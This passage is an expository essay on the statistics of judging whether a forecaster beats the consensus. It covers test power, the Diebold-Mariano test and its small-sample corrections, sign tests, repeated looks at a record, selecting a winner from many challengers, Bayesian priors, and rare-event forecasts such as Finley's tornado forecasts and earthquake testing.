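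Automation can produce many more questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used AI agents to write and resolve 1,499 of them. On a subset, they report a significant difference between two forecasting methods with Brier scores of 0.132 and 0.141. A typical tournament would have little chance of detecting a gap that small. But 121 of the 1,499 questions concern diplomacy over the war in Gaza and 61 concern Iran's nuclear programme. The researchers checked that questions within a topic are about different things, and they mostly are, but their answers can still depend on the same event, such as a ceasefire.

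### What small samples do to published claims

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), which tests whether language models forecast better after deliberating with each other, shows how arbitrary a "not significant" result can be when a test has low power. On 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament, deliberation improved the average log score by 0.020 (p = 0.017) when different models shared the same information. When each model held different information, the improvement was slightly larger, at 0.022, but the p-value was 0.18 because the changes varied twice as much from question to question. These results don't show that deliberation works in the first case but not in the second.

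The study also reports the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that the test would detect with 80% power. It was 0.023 in the first case and 0.047 in the second. If the true improvement in the first case were 0.020, about a third of such studies would fail to detect it. Every comparison should report this figure so readers can see how large an edge could have gone undetected. A record of 30 independent yes/no forecasts, each about 10 points from the consensus, has a minimum detectable effect of 0.045, more than four times the edge of a challenger who is exactly right.

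A significant lead on such a record overstates the edge, as in the five-month example, but by less as questions accumulate. The table below is for a challenger whose probabilities are exactly right and differ from the consensus by 10 points on questions near 50%, which gives a true edge of 0.010.

| Independent questions | Chance of a significant result | Smallest significant lead | Average lead when significant |
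|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14% | 0.030 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 26% | 0.016 | 0.022 |
| 300 | 53% | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| 620 | 80% | 0.007 | 0.011 |

With 30 questions, the challenger needs a lead of at least about three times its true edge to pass the test, and the average passing lead is almost four times that edge. Announced leads will therefore be exaggerated if challengers announce only significant results, even if nobody cheats. Later records will then tend to show a smaller lead, even if the forecaster's skill hasn't changed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a similar problem in AI research, where Card and colleagues found in 2020 that many test sets in GLUE, a collection of language tasks, were too small to detect the improvements researchers were reporting.

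A significant result on a short record is also weak evidence that the challenger has any edge at all. A challenger with no edge passes 5% of the time, however many questions there are. With 30 questions, the exactly right challenger passes 14% of the time, which is less than three times as often. With 620 questions, she passes sixteen times as often. If one challenger in ten is exactly right and the others have no edge, about three in four of those who pass on 30 questions will have no edge, compared with about one in three of those who pass on 620.

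### Whether an undetectable edge matters

Bosse said that being consistently off by about 10 percentage points matters, and that standard tests have trouble detecting even an error that large. This was in reply to a reader of the Metaculus Journal simulation, who suggested that if two forecasters are too close for 100 questions to separate them, perhaps it doesn't matter which one people listen to.

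A challenger's edge can earn her a lot of money long before an outsider could verify it. Suppose a market offers contracts at 50 cents on unrelated events that each have a 60% chance, and the challenger knows this. Her edge in Brier score is 0.01, which a test on 100 questions would detect about a quarter of the time. MacKay explains the Kelly rule, which maximises the long-run growth of a bettor's money. Under this rule, she stakes 20% of her money each time, and the logarithm of her money grows by an average of about 0.02 per bet. After 100 bets, she would typically have more than seven times what she started with, before fees.

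The number of questions needed to detect an edge doesn't depend only on its size. Suppose the consensus forecast is 50% for each of a series of events whose true probability is 70%. A challenger who forecasts 70% has an edge of 0.04, which takes about 130 questions to detect. One who forecasts 51% has an edge of only 0.004, yet about 35 questions are enough, because her small, consistent move in the right direction is almost the only difference between the two scores. The test can therefore establish that she is better than the consensus even though her advantage is almost worthless.

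Average scores among the top 20 in a recent Metaculus tournament differed by about 0.05. Another reader took this as evidence that the simulated differences were too small, but gaps between observed scores include luck. The simulation's results imply that over 50 questions, chance typically shifts the difference between the perfect forecaster and the noisiest one by nearly 0.06 in either direction.

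The objection is more persuasive for someone who has to choose between two free forecasts. If they differ by 10 percentage points and one of them is exactly right, the better one will be ahead after 100 questions about 84% of the time, so it is sensible to follow the leader without waiting for statistical significance. Publishing a claim to beat the experts, or betting on it, requires stronger evidence. If the events in the betting example had a 50% chance, the same stakes would typically leave the challenger with about 13% of her starting money after 100 bets.

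## Significance tests for a short series of forecasts

People who claim to beat the consensus usually point to a monthly or quarterly series of forecasts. Economists test such series with a method that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe it as essentially a robust t-statistic, which is an average divided by a standard error that allows for irregularities in the data. It works with any score and doesn't require knowing how either side made its forecasts. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2012), Diebold complains that much of the later literature uses the test to compare statistical models, when its purpose was to compare forecasts. Comparing a market's forecasts with a survey's fits that purpose.

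### A 25-month example

Suppose a market and a survey of economists both forecast monthly inflation for 25 months. The economists miss by 0.10 percentage points on average and the market by 0.08, so the mean score difference is 0.02. If the monthly differences have a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of the mean is 0.05/√25 = 0.01 and the t-statistic is 0.02/0.01 = 2.0.

With 25 observations, a two-sided test at the 5% level requires a t-statistic of at least 2.06 in either direction. The market's lead has a p-value of 0.057, so it narrowly misses significance. Someone who had declared beforehand that only a lead for the market would count could use a one-sided test, as in the sample-size calculations above, and report a p-value of 0.028.

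If the market's true edge is 0.02, a 25-month record has only a 48% chance of giving a significant two-sided result. For 80% power, the number of months has to be about

(1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.05/0.02)² ≈ 49,

or 51 after allowing for the fact that the analyst has to estimate the standard deviation. If the observed lead exaggerates the edge and the true value is 0.01, the test needs about 198 months.

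These figures treat the months as independent. Diebold and Mariano's statistic replaces the ordinary standard error with one that allows for autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby months to resemble each other:

DM = d̄ / √(V/n), where V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₕ₋₁).

Here d̄ is the mean score difference, n is the number of forecasts, γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γⱼ is the covariance between differences j months apart. The forecasts look h months ahead. The sum stops at h − 1 because forecasts made h or more months apart cover no months in common. Two forecasts of inflation over the coming year, made a month apart, share eleven months, so one surprise affects both.

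Suppose the differences in neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.3 and those further apart are uncorrelated. V is then 1.6 times the ordinary variance, which raises the standard error in the example to 0.0126 and lowers the t-statistic to 1.6. The effective sample size is about 16 months.

### Why the original test rejects too often

Diebold and Mariano compared their statistic with the normal distribution, as if V were known. But V has to be estimated, and in a short record the estimate is usually too low. The deviations of the score differences from their average always add up to zero, so an estimate that included the covariances at every distance would be zero whatever the data. For forecasts twelve months ahead, the formula includes eleven covariances, a large share of those in a 25-month record. If the differences are independent, the estimate averages 29% of the true variance.

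The long-run variance estimate can even be negative, in which case the test statistic can't be computed. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) show in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* that this happens often with forecasts made several steps ahead in small samples.

In 1997, Harvey, Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed multiplying the DM statistic by

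√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)/n]

and comparing the result with the t distribution, which has a higher bar for small samples. With 25 months, the multiplier is 0.54 for forecasts twelve months ahead and 0.98 for forecasts one month ahead. At one month ahead, the corrected test is simply the ordinary t-test. Even there, the correction can decide the outcome. The original version gives the inflation example a statistic of 2.04 and a p-value of 0.041, so the market's lead is significant by the 1995 method and not by the 1997 one.

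A newer remedy is called fixed-smoothing. *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2020) applies two versions of it to the Diebold-Mariano test. The first gives each covariance a weight that declines steadily with distance, so the estimate of V can't be negative. Its critical value comes from a distribution that accounts for the noise in this estimate. That value is 2.41 for 40 quarterly forecasts and 2.57 for 25 monthly ones, compared with 1.96 for the normal distribution. The second version estimates V from the slowest cycles in the series and uses a t distribution with few degrees of freedom (six for 40 quarters).

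In *ForeComp*, a software package for these tests, Shin and Schor (2026) simulated how often each test gives a false positive when two forecasters are equally accurate. One forecaster always predicts zero and the other predicts the average of recent values, and the simulated series is designed to give both the same expected squared error. The table shows each test's false positive rate, which should be 5%, averaged over four versions of the simulation with 25 observations.

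| Steps ahead | Original test (1995) | Corrected test (1997) | Fixed-smoothing, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 5% | 4% |
| 3 | 12% | 7% | 6% |
| 12 | 35% | 13% | 8% |

The original test is only slightly too lenient for forecasts one step ahead. At twelve steps ahead, it finds a significant difference in a third of comparisons between equally accurate forecasters, and none of the three methods is fully reliable.

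In an online appendix, Coroneo and Iacone report similar simulations with 40 observations. The original test was wrong 7.5% to 17.3% of the time, depending on how long the autocorrelation lasted, while their two recommended tests were wrong 3.9% to 6.4% of the time. When Shin and Schor adjusted every test to the same error rate, the fixed-smoothing tests detected real differences about as often as the older tests, or slightly more often. Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo (2024), in *Survey density forecast comparison in small samples*, found that the fixed-smoothing approach also keeps to its stated error rate when forecasters give a whole probability distribution.

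Forecasts of the very near future can have autocorrelated score differences too, and then the formula for V leaves out covariances that matter. Coroneo and Iacone found a case in the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters. They compared the survey's median forecast of current-quarter unemployment from 2007 to 2016 with a forecast of no change. The original test gave a statistic of 2.83, which looks like strong evidence for the economists, but the score differences in neighbouring quarters had a correlation of 0.67. Once the standard error allowed for this, the statistic fell to 1.81, which isn't significant even at the 10% level under fixed-smoothing.

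The analyst still has to choose how many covariances to include. For the same survey's forecasts of output growth over the same ten years, Shin and Schor found that the first fixed-smoothing version gives a significant result with a window of one, two or three quarters, but not with any longer window. The choice therefore belongs among the rules to fix in advance.

In 2010, Rustam Ibragimov and Ulrich Müller proposed a cruder method that is easier to explain. An analyst with 25 months could split them into five blocks of five, average the score difference in each block, and run an ordinary t-test on the five averages. With so few averages, the t-statistic has to reach 2.78 to be significant. In Shin and Schor's main simulations with 75 observations, this method was wrong between 4.5% and 5.5% of the time, but with 1,000 observations it had much less power than the other methods.

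### The sign test and what it discards

An even simpler test ignores the size of the score differences and counts the months each side won. If each side is equally likely to win, the number of wins is distributed like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Over 25 months, the market needs 18 wins for significance at the 5% level. Seventeen wins give a two-sided p-value of 0.11.

The sign test doesn't require a standard deviation or any assumption about the shape of the distribution, so one extreme month can't distort it. But it assumes that the months are independent, and it drops ties, which may be common when the forecaster and the consensus both forecast inflation to one decimal place.

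The sign test is simpler than the t-test but less powerful. If the differences in the inflation example follow a normal distribution with a true edge of 0.02, the market does better in 66% of the months. The sign test then has a 33% chance of detecting the edge, compared with 48% for the t-test. In long records with normally distributed differences, the sign test needs about 157 months to match the power of a t-test on 100 months.

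A more serious problem is that the sign test favors forecasters who underrate rare events, because they can win most months and still be less accurate on average. Suppose an event happens in 10% of months. The consensus correctly says 10%, and a challenger says 5%. The challenger's Brier score is better by 0.0075 in a month without the event and worse by 0.0925 in a month with it. Its average edge is therefore −0.0025, yet it wins nine months out of ten and would pass the sign test on 99.8% of 25-month records.

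The opposite mistake matters for claims about shocks. A challenger that is slightly less accurate than the consensus in ordinary months but much more accurate in a few extraordinary ones can have a large overall advantage and still win fewer months.

The t-test uses the size of each win or loss, but one large win can't make the result significant. If a market matches the consensus in every month except one, which it wins, its t-statistic is exactly 1, however large the win and however long the record. Over 25 months, a market with equal-sized wins and ties in all other months needs at least four wins to exceed 2.06, the two-sided 5% critical value.

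### Looking at the record more than once

A 5% significance test has a 5% false positive rate only if the analyst runs it once, on a date fixed in advance. Testing monthly data every month and announcing the first significant result raises that rate. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated repeated testing with 600 forecasts from two equally good forecasters. They ran a one-sided t-test after 150, 300, 450 and 600 forecasts, stopped at the first significant lead, and got a false positive 12% of the time. The rate reached 15% in some of their simulations. It depends on the number of tests, and a longer record doesn't reduce it. Twenty equally spaced two-sided tests would raise it to about 25%.

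This can happen unintentionally. Henzi and Ziegel note that researchers often try a method on a manageable part of the data and continue only if the results are promising.

One solution is to treat the evaluation as a series of bets. A sceptic of the consensus starts with $1. Before each outcome, she places a bet at odds that would give her no expected profit if the consensus were at least as accurate as the challenger. If that hypothesis holds every month, her expected wealth never exceeds $1, and her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. She can therefore check her wealth as often as she likes and stop at any time, and reaching $20 will still be significant at the 5% level. Statisticians call her wealth an e-value.

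For the Brier score, the odds depend on the midpoint m between the two forecasts, because the consensus and the challenger have the same expected score if the true probability is m. If the sceptic bets according to the challenger's probability p, an event multiplies her money by p/m and a non-event multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − m). The invented five-month record at the start shows how slowly her money can grow. In January, the consensus said 70%, the challenger said 60% and the event happened, so $1 becomes 0.60/0.65 = $0.92. She has $0.86 after February, $0.98 after March, $0.91 after April and $1.36 after May, the month of the challenger's great success.

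This flexibility reduces power. In the earlier example of the pair who say 30% and 40% every month, where 40% is correct, a single one-sided test needs about 590 months for 80% power. The sceptic needs about 800 months for an 80% chance of reaching $20, even though she bets on the right probability. But she can stop as soon as she reaches $20, and half the time she would do so within about 420 months. The loss of power is greater when forecasts look several steps ahead, because each bet takes longer to settle and the methods for combining overlapping bets are inefficient. With plenty of data, the loss may not matter. In Henzi and Ziegel's comparison of rain forecasts at four airports, each with more than 1,000 days of results, the e-values and the conventional tests mostly led to the same conclusions.

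A sceptic who reaches $20 refutes the claim that the consensus was at least as good in every month. Choe and Ramdas object that hardly anyone believes this about two unrelated forecasters, so refuting it shows only that the challenger was better some of the time. Their own method estimates the challenger's average edge to date. It draws a band around the running average of the score differences, and the band has a 95% chance of containing the true average edge at every point in the record simultaneously. The method allows the edge to change from month to month, which is realistic for a young market that is still gaining traders. When they applied it to forecasts of 25,165 baseball games over ten years, it showed the betting odds ahead of FiveThirtyEight from about the 10,000th game onwards.

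For the inflation example, an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the market's edge runs from −0.001 to 0.041. A band that stays valid every time the analyst checks the record has to be wider. Even if the analyst knows the standard deviation and tunes the band to be as narrow as possible in month 25, it extends about three standard errors to each side, from −0.010 to 0.050. The market's lead would have to be about 0.03, instead of 0.02, for the band to exclude zero. This is a demanding standard for an analyst who can commit to a single date, but a reasonable one when a market's running record is public and a press release can go out at any time.

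### Picking the winner out of a crowd

Testing many forecasters raises the chance of a false positive, much as testing one forecaster repeatedly does. Suppose 100 forecasters each play 25 independent contests against the consensus, with a 50% chance of winning each. The best of them will win about 19. Judged alone, a record of 19 wins looks like strong evidence of skill (one-sided p = 0.007), but the chance that at least one of the 100 forecasters wins 19 or more is 52%. The best record would need at least 21 wins to be significant at the 5% level.

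The inflation example has the same problem. A market with no edge would have a 2.8% chance of leading by two standard errors or more. The best of ten independent challengers with no edge would have a 25% chance of doing so, and the best of 100 would have a 94% chance.

Real challengers' records are correlated, so 100 of them may amount to only a few independent attempts. Halbert White's reality check, which he published in 2000, allows for this. It tests the hypothesis that no challenger in the group has an edge over the consensus, in four steps:

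1. Compute every challenger's average score difference and note the largest.
2. Subtract each challenger's average from its monthly differences, which creates a set of records in which nobody has an edge.
3. Build an artificial history by drawing months at random from these records, with replacement. Each draw takes the results of all challengers for that month together, which preserves the correlation between them, and consecutive months stay together in blocks to preserve autocorrelation. Note the largest average in this history.
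4. Repeat the third step thousands of times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories whose largest average is at least as large as the real one.

The threshold for significance rises as in the coin-tossing example if the challengers are independent, but it hardly rises if they are all near-copies of each other, because the largest average then behaves like that of a single forecaster.

The second step of White's procedure gives every challenger an edge of exactly zero. Poor forecasters with erratic records then produce large leads in the artificial histories, which makes it harder for a good forecaster to pass. Adding bad entrants to a group could therefore keep a real winner from being detected. Peter Hansen tried to fix this in 2005 with a test that divides each lead by its standard error, so that erratic records don't dominate, and leaves clearly inferior challengers with their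 negative averages. It usually has more power as a result. With only 25 months to draw from, though, the artificial histories are a rough guide under either method.

Both tests also require the complete list of challengers, which outsiders seldom have. A prediction market may offer contracts on inflation, unemployment and growth at several horizons, but announce only the series in which it did best. Although the market is a single forecaster, each of its series counts as a challenger because the best was chosen from all of them. Anyone who can't reconstruct the list has to test the chosen series on new months.

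### Starting from a small edge

All these tests assume that the forecaster's edge is zero and measure how surprising the data would be if that were true. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the size of the edge set before seeing the record, and updates it using the record.

For the inflation example, a reasonable prior might be a normal distribution with a mean of 0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.005. Since the consensus misses by 0.10 on average, this means that a typical challenger is 2% more accurate, and that about 95% of challengers are between 8% less accurate and 12% more accurate. If the prior has a standard deviation τ and the observed lead has a standard error s, the estimated edge is a weighted average of the lead and the prior mean, in which the lead has weight

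τ²/(τ² + s²) = 0.005²/(0.005² + 0.01²) = 0.2.

The estimate is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.002 = 0.0056, which reduces the market's apparent 20% advantage in accuracy to less than 6%. The probability that the market has any edge at all, which is what most people want when they misread a p-value, rises from 66% before the record to 89% after it.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Weight on the record | Estimated edge | Chance of a positive edge, before | Chance of a positive edge, after |
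|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 6% | 0.003 | 79% | 90% |
| 0.005 | 20% | 0.006 | 66% | 89% |
| 0.010 | 50% | 0.011 | 58% | 94% |

The priors in the table lead to quite similar conclusions about whether the market is better but very different ones about how much better. More data reduce the disagreement. If the market kept the same lead of 0.02 over the next 25 months, the middle estimate would rise to 0.008 and the probability of a positive edge to about 97%.

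Shrinkage also corrects for selection, provided the prior correctly describes the group the winner came from. If 100 forecasters have equal skill, the correct prior has no spread, so the winner's record gets no weight and the estimated lead shrinks to zero. In practice, analysts can estimate the spread from the records of all the challengers in a tournament, which again requires the complete list.

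Others can examine the prior an analyst chooses, which matters because an enthusiast may choose a wide one. To keep nine-tenths of the market's lead, for instance, an analyst would need a prior standard deviation of about 0.028. That means believing, before seeing any data, that about one challenger in six beats a panel of professional economists by 30% or more.

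## Forecasts of rare events

If a record contains 5,000 forecasts of events that each have a 1% chance, only about fifty of those events will happen. Those fifty supply most of the evidence about who forecasts better, so adding questions helps mainly by adding events that happen.

### One percent against two

Suppose the consensus gives each of 100 unrelated events a 1% chance, and a challenger correctly gives each a 2% chance. When an event doesn't happen, the challenger's Brier score is worse than the consensus's by 0.02² − 0.01² = 0.0003. When one does, her score is better by 0.99² − 0.98² = 0.0197. She can expect to lose slightly on 98% of the questions, but each event makes up for about 66 non-events. She beats the consensus overall only if at least two of the 100 events happen, which has a 60% chance.

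The forecaster's edge is 0.0001 per question. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 4,850 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two forecasters. Collecting that many at ten a month would take about forty years. Two other ways of judging the same record need far fewer questions.

| What the record has to show | Questions | Expected events |
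|---|---|---|
| The challenger has the better expected Brier score | 4,850 | 97 |
| The true rate is above the consensus's 1% | 790 | 16 |
| The likelihood ratio favours the challenger by 20 to 1 (on average, in logarithms) | 765 | 15 |

As with the pair who said 30% and 40%, most of the gap arises because a test for an edge has to rule out the rate at which the two forecasters would be equally accurate, which is 1.5% here rather than 1%. The rest arises because a test that assumes a rate of 1% allows for less random variation and so has a lower threshold.

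Refuting the consensus is therefore much easier than beating it. If the challenger had said 5%, the same 790 questions would still usually be enough to refute the consensus's 1%, but the consensus would be the better forecast because 1% is closer than 5% to the true rate of 2%.

The comparison is slightly easier with the log score, requiring about 3,900 questions and 78 events. The two forecasters would have the same expected log score if the true rate were 1.44%.

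### More questions without more events

When events are rare, the number of them a test needs depends almost entirely on the ratio between the challenger's probability and the consensus probability. The table shows the Brier score test for challengers whose probabilities are exactly right and twice those of the consensus.

| Consensus | Challenger | Questions | Expected events |
|---|---|---|---|
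| 10% | 20% | 400 | 79 |
| 1% | 2% | 4,850 | 97 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 49,400 | 99 |

If events are ten times rarer, the test needs about ten times as many questions to collect roughly the same number of events. Larger errors take fewer events to detect. The test needs about 30 events if the true rate is ten times the consensus estimate, but about 220 if the true rate is only 1.5 times the estimate.

Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*, found a similar limit when testing whether a measurement is related to a rare event. In one of their simulations, the measurement averaged 0.3 standard deviations lower when the event happened. They kept the number of events at 50 and raised total observations from 100 to 20,000. They report that the power of two standard correlation tests stayed between 0.5 and 0.6. When they instead kept the total at 20,000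 and added events, the power reached 1 at 500 events.

A simple calculation explains the ceiling. The test in effect compares the average measurement for the events with the average for the non-events. With 50 events and m non-events, the standard error of the difference is √(1/50 + 1/m), which can't fall below 0.141 however large m is. A true difference of 0.3 is then at most 2.1 standard errors, so a two-sided test detects it at most 56% of the time. The same formula gives a power of 54% with 1,000 observations but only about 32% with 100. The first few hundred non-events therefore probably help more than Huang and colleagues' summary suggests, though later ones add almost nothing.

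This simulation doesn't compare two forecasters, but if the measurement is a forecaster's stated probability, the test shows whether she gives higher probabilities before events than before non-events. This is called resolution, and an analyst can test it after discarding most of the non-events. In a sample of 100,000, Huang and colleagues got nearly the same power by keeping all the events and only about 2,000 non-events. An analyst who wants to check calibration still needs to know how many non-events there were, because without that number she can't tell a 1% event rate from a 2% rate.

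### A record with no events

If an event has probability p on each of n independent questions, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n questions without an event, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. It is a special case of the exact binomial interval that *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* recommends for rare events. (If the interval is two-sided, its upper limit is about 3.7/n.)

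If a hundred questions pass without an event, we can reject rates above 3% at 95% confidence, but not the consensus's 1% or the challenger's 2%. Rejecting 2% would take 149 such questions, and rejecting 1% would take 299. The likelihood ratio after a hundred is (0.99/0.98)¹⁰⁰, or 2.8 to 1 in favour of the consensus, which is weak evidence.

The scores, however, would put the consensus ahead on every question, and anyone who had said 0% ahead of both. A t-test would be even more misleading. All hundred score differences would equal −0.0003, so their standard deviation would be zero and the t-statistic infinite. That would make the consensus's lead look certain, even though a challenger who is exactly right has a 13% chance of producing this record.

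### How the scores treat very low probabilities

The expected Brier score depends on the absolute difference between the forecast and the true probability. A forecaster who says 0% therefore has a better expected score than anyone who says more than twice the true probability. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* illustrates this with a true probability of 0.1%, which is close to the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck in 2009. Someone who called such an earthquake impossible would have a better expected Brier score than someone who gave it a 0.3% chance.

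The log score would rank the 0.3% forecast higher, because it sets no limit on the penalty when an event given zero probability occurs. Under the log score, even a forecast of a thousandth of the true rate does worse than a forecast of four times the true rate, while the Brier score ranks them the other way round. The paper suggests the log score for systems that issue public alarms, where overconfidence can lead to deaths, and considers the Brier score suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous.

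### Finley's tornado forecasts

In 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of a three-month experiment in forecasting tornadoes. He stated whether conditions favoured a tornado in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, usually for the next eight hours. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) gives the combined results.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
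|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time.

But Finley did have skill. Of his 100 tornado forecasts, 28 were correct, whereas forecasts made at random would have been correct about 1.8 times on average. Gilbert proposed a measure that subtracts the hits expected by chance. There were 123 occasions with a tornado, a forecast of one, or both, so Finley's score was (28 − 1.8)/(123 − 1.8) = 0.22. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast (55%) and subtracted the share of quiet occasions with a false alarm (2.6%), which gives 0.52. On both measures, never forecasting a tornado scores zero.

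There were enough tornadoes to establish Finley's skill because his forecasts were so informative. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page by the Australian weather research body CAWCR, calculates an odds ratio of about 45, which means that the odds of a tornado were about 45 times as high when Finley forecast one as when he forecast none. The page wrongly describes this ratio as the odds that a tornado forecast would be a hit rather than a false alarm, though 72 of his 100 tornado forecasts were false alarms.

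Finley's forecasts contained useful information, but because they allowed only yes or no, they do badly even under a proper score. If "tornado" counts as 100% and "no tornado" as 0%, his Brier score is 0.034, worse than the 0.018 for never forecasting a tornado. Tornadoes followed 28% of his "tornado" forecasts and 0.85% of his "no tornado" forecasts. If he had given those probabilities instead, he would have scored 0.0153, better than the 0.0179 for always forecasting the overall rate of 1.8%. This slightly overstates how well he could have done, because he couldn't have known these rates in advance.

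Errors in recording outcomes also matter more when events are rare. Finley thought his 800 or so reporting stations were too few to cover the districts. If unreported tornadoes occurred in a dozen of his 72 apparent false alarms, 40% of his tornado forecasts were correct instead of 28%.

### Testing earthquake forecasts

Seismologists have built a permanent system for testing forecasts of rare events. The Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models project (RELM) collected forecasts for California. Its successor, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), also tests forecasts for Japan, New Zealand, Italy, much of the Pacific and the whole globe, according to *Residual analysis methods for space–time point processes* (2012). The tests are prospective, so the forecasts must predate the earthquakes.

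A typical forecast divides a region into squares a tenth of a degree wide and gives the expected number of earthquakes in each square and magnitude band over five years. The Italian test region has 8,993 squares. Most of them will contain no target earthquake, so the number of squares is a poor measure of how much evidence the experiment provides.

RELM's original tests check whether a model is consistent with the observed earthquakes. The number test compares the total number of earthquakes with the number the model forecast. The likelihood test simulates many earthquake catalogues from the model and calculates the log-likelihood of each, the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. The model fails if the real catalogue has a much lower log-likelihood than the simulated ones. Later tests examine the locations and magnitudes separately.

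*Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) points out that catalogues with more earthquakes tend to have lower log-likelihoods. A model that predicts too many earthquakes therefore has a lower threshold for passing the likelihood test, and can pass trivially. A revised version of the test removes most of this dependence on the number of earthquakes.

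These tests also don't show which of two models is better. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) explains that each test assumes the model under examination is true, so the null hypothesis changes from one model to the next. One model can therefore fail while another passes, even if the first gave the observed earthquakes a higher probability. RELM also had a test based on the likelihood ratio of two models, which *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2021) interprets as a variant of the Diebold-Mariano test.

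Some participants objected to likelihood tests altogether. *A RELM earthquake forecast based on pattern informatics* calls them overly sensitive to the least probable events. An earthquake might strike a square where one model gave it a one-in-10,000 chance and another gave it one in a million. That 100-to-1 ratio would cancel a two-to-one advantage for the second model on six or seven other earthquakes. The penalty is fair because the second model was far more confident that no earthquake would strike there, but a ranking that depends on one earthquake could easily change with the next.

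CSEP also tried a score that works like a betting pool. In each square, models that gave the outcome a higher probability than the average win points from the rest. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* proves that this score is improper when three or more models compete. It is also improper when the organisers compare models two at a time but rank several by their winnings against the same reference model. If the true chance is 0.1% and the reference forecast is 0.4%, a forecast of 0% has higher expected winnings than a forecast of 0.1%. An evaluator who measures challengers against a consensus could make the same mistake.

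The Brier and log scores avoid this bias, but they still need enough earthquakes to distinguish between forecasts. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* considers 10,000 squares, each with a true probability of 0.1%, so about ten should have an earthquake. It compares the correct forecast with one a third as high. If an evaluator picks a winner only when a confidence interval for the score difference excludes zero, they would identify the correct forecast 21% of the time with the Brier score and 30% with the log score. Otherwise the result would almost always be inconclusive. The log score needs at least twelve squares with earthquakes to identify the correct forecast, and the Brier score needs at least thirteen. The paper recommends that organisers make this calculation before the experiment starts.

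Differences over location are often easier to settle. If two models forecast the same total number of earthquakes, then under RELM's assumptions the likelihood ratio depends only on their forecasts for the squares where earthquakes occur. Suppose one model correctly puts 90% of earthquakes in the northern half of a region, while another puts half of them there. If the earthquakes were independent, the likelihood ratio would typically reach 20 to 1 in favor of the first model after about eight of them. But earthquakes trigger aftershocks, so eight in one cluster provide much less evidence than eight scattered over five years.

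As a result of the RELM experiment, California's seismic hazard map now incorporates adaptive smoothing, which performed well on several measures. This approach estimates future earthquake rates by spreading out the locations of past earthquakes, more widely where there have been few. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) relates CSEP's likelihood tests to the wider theory of scoring rules, using fifteen years of Italian earthquakes of magnitude 4 and above.

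Seismologists use low thresholds of this kind to get enough events. The RELM experiment counted earthquakes from about magnitude 5. Those of magnitude 7 are roughly a hundred times rarer, so a model's success in RELM mostly reflects how well it forecasts moderate earthquakes. Users have to assume that this success extends to destructive ones.

### Whether an event happens and how large it is

*On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013) distinguishes yes/no bets from exposures whose gains or losses vary in size. Most real exposures are of the second kind, and a yes/no forecast captures them poorly.

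In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) describes a trader who expects the market to rise but has bet on a fall. These positions are compatible. If there is a 70% chance of a 1% rise and a 30% chance of a 10% fall, the market will probably go up, but the average outcome is a loss of 2.3%. A forecaster who says 70% has the probability of a rise exactly right, but anyone who buys because of that forecast should expect to lose money.

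Taleb's main theorem concerns the average size of an event that exceeds a high threshold. If the variable has thin tails, like the normal distribution, this average is close to the threshold. For example, normally distributed values more than four standard deviations above the mean average about 4.2 standard deviations above it. For fat-tailed variables, such as deaths in wars, the chance of exceeding a level K falls roughly as K^(−α), where α is the tail index. The average event above K is then α/(α − 1) times K, provided α is greater than 1.

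Suppose two forecasters each say, correctly, that there is a 1% chance of a war with more than a million deaths. One believes the tail index is 3, so that such a war would kill 1.5 million people on average. The other believes it is 1.15, which makes the average 7.7 million. Their expected death tolls differ by a factor of five, but their yes/no forecasts are identical, so no score based on those forecasts can distinguish the forecasters. Taleb goes further and argues that a good yes/no record may sometimes indicate poor performance in practice. That may be true of someone who profits from many small successes while ignoring rare disasters, but it doesn't follow for forecasters in general.

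Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that tournaments were meant to improve intelligence analysts' answers to questions that would soon have a clear outcome, not to measure the size of disasters. The organisers chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock and his co-authors also argue that nobody can avoid judging probabilities. Governments can't prepare for every conceivable catastrophe, so they have to decide which are likely enough to justify the cost. Without such judgments, anyone with a frightening story could block a new technology.

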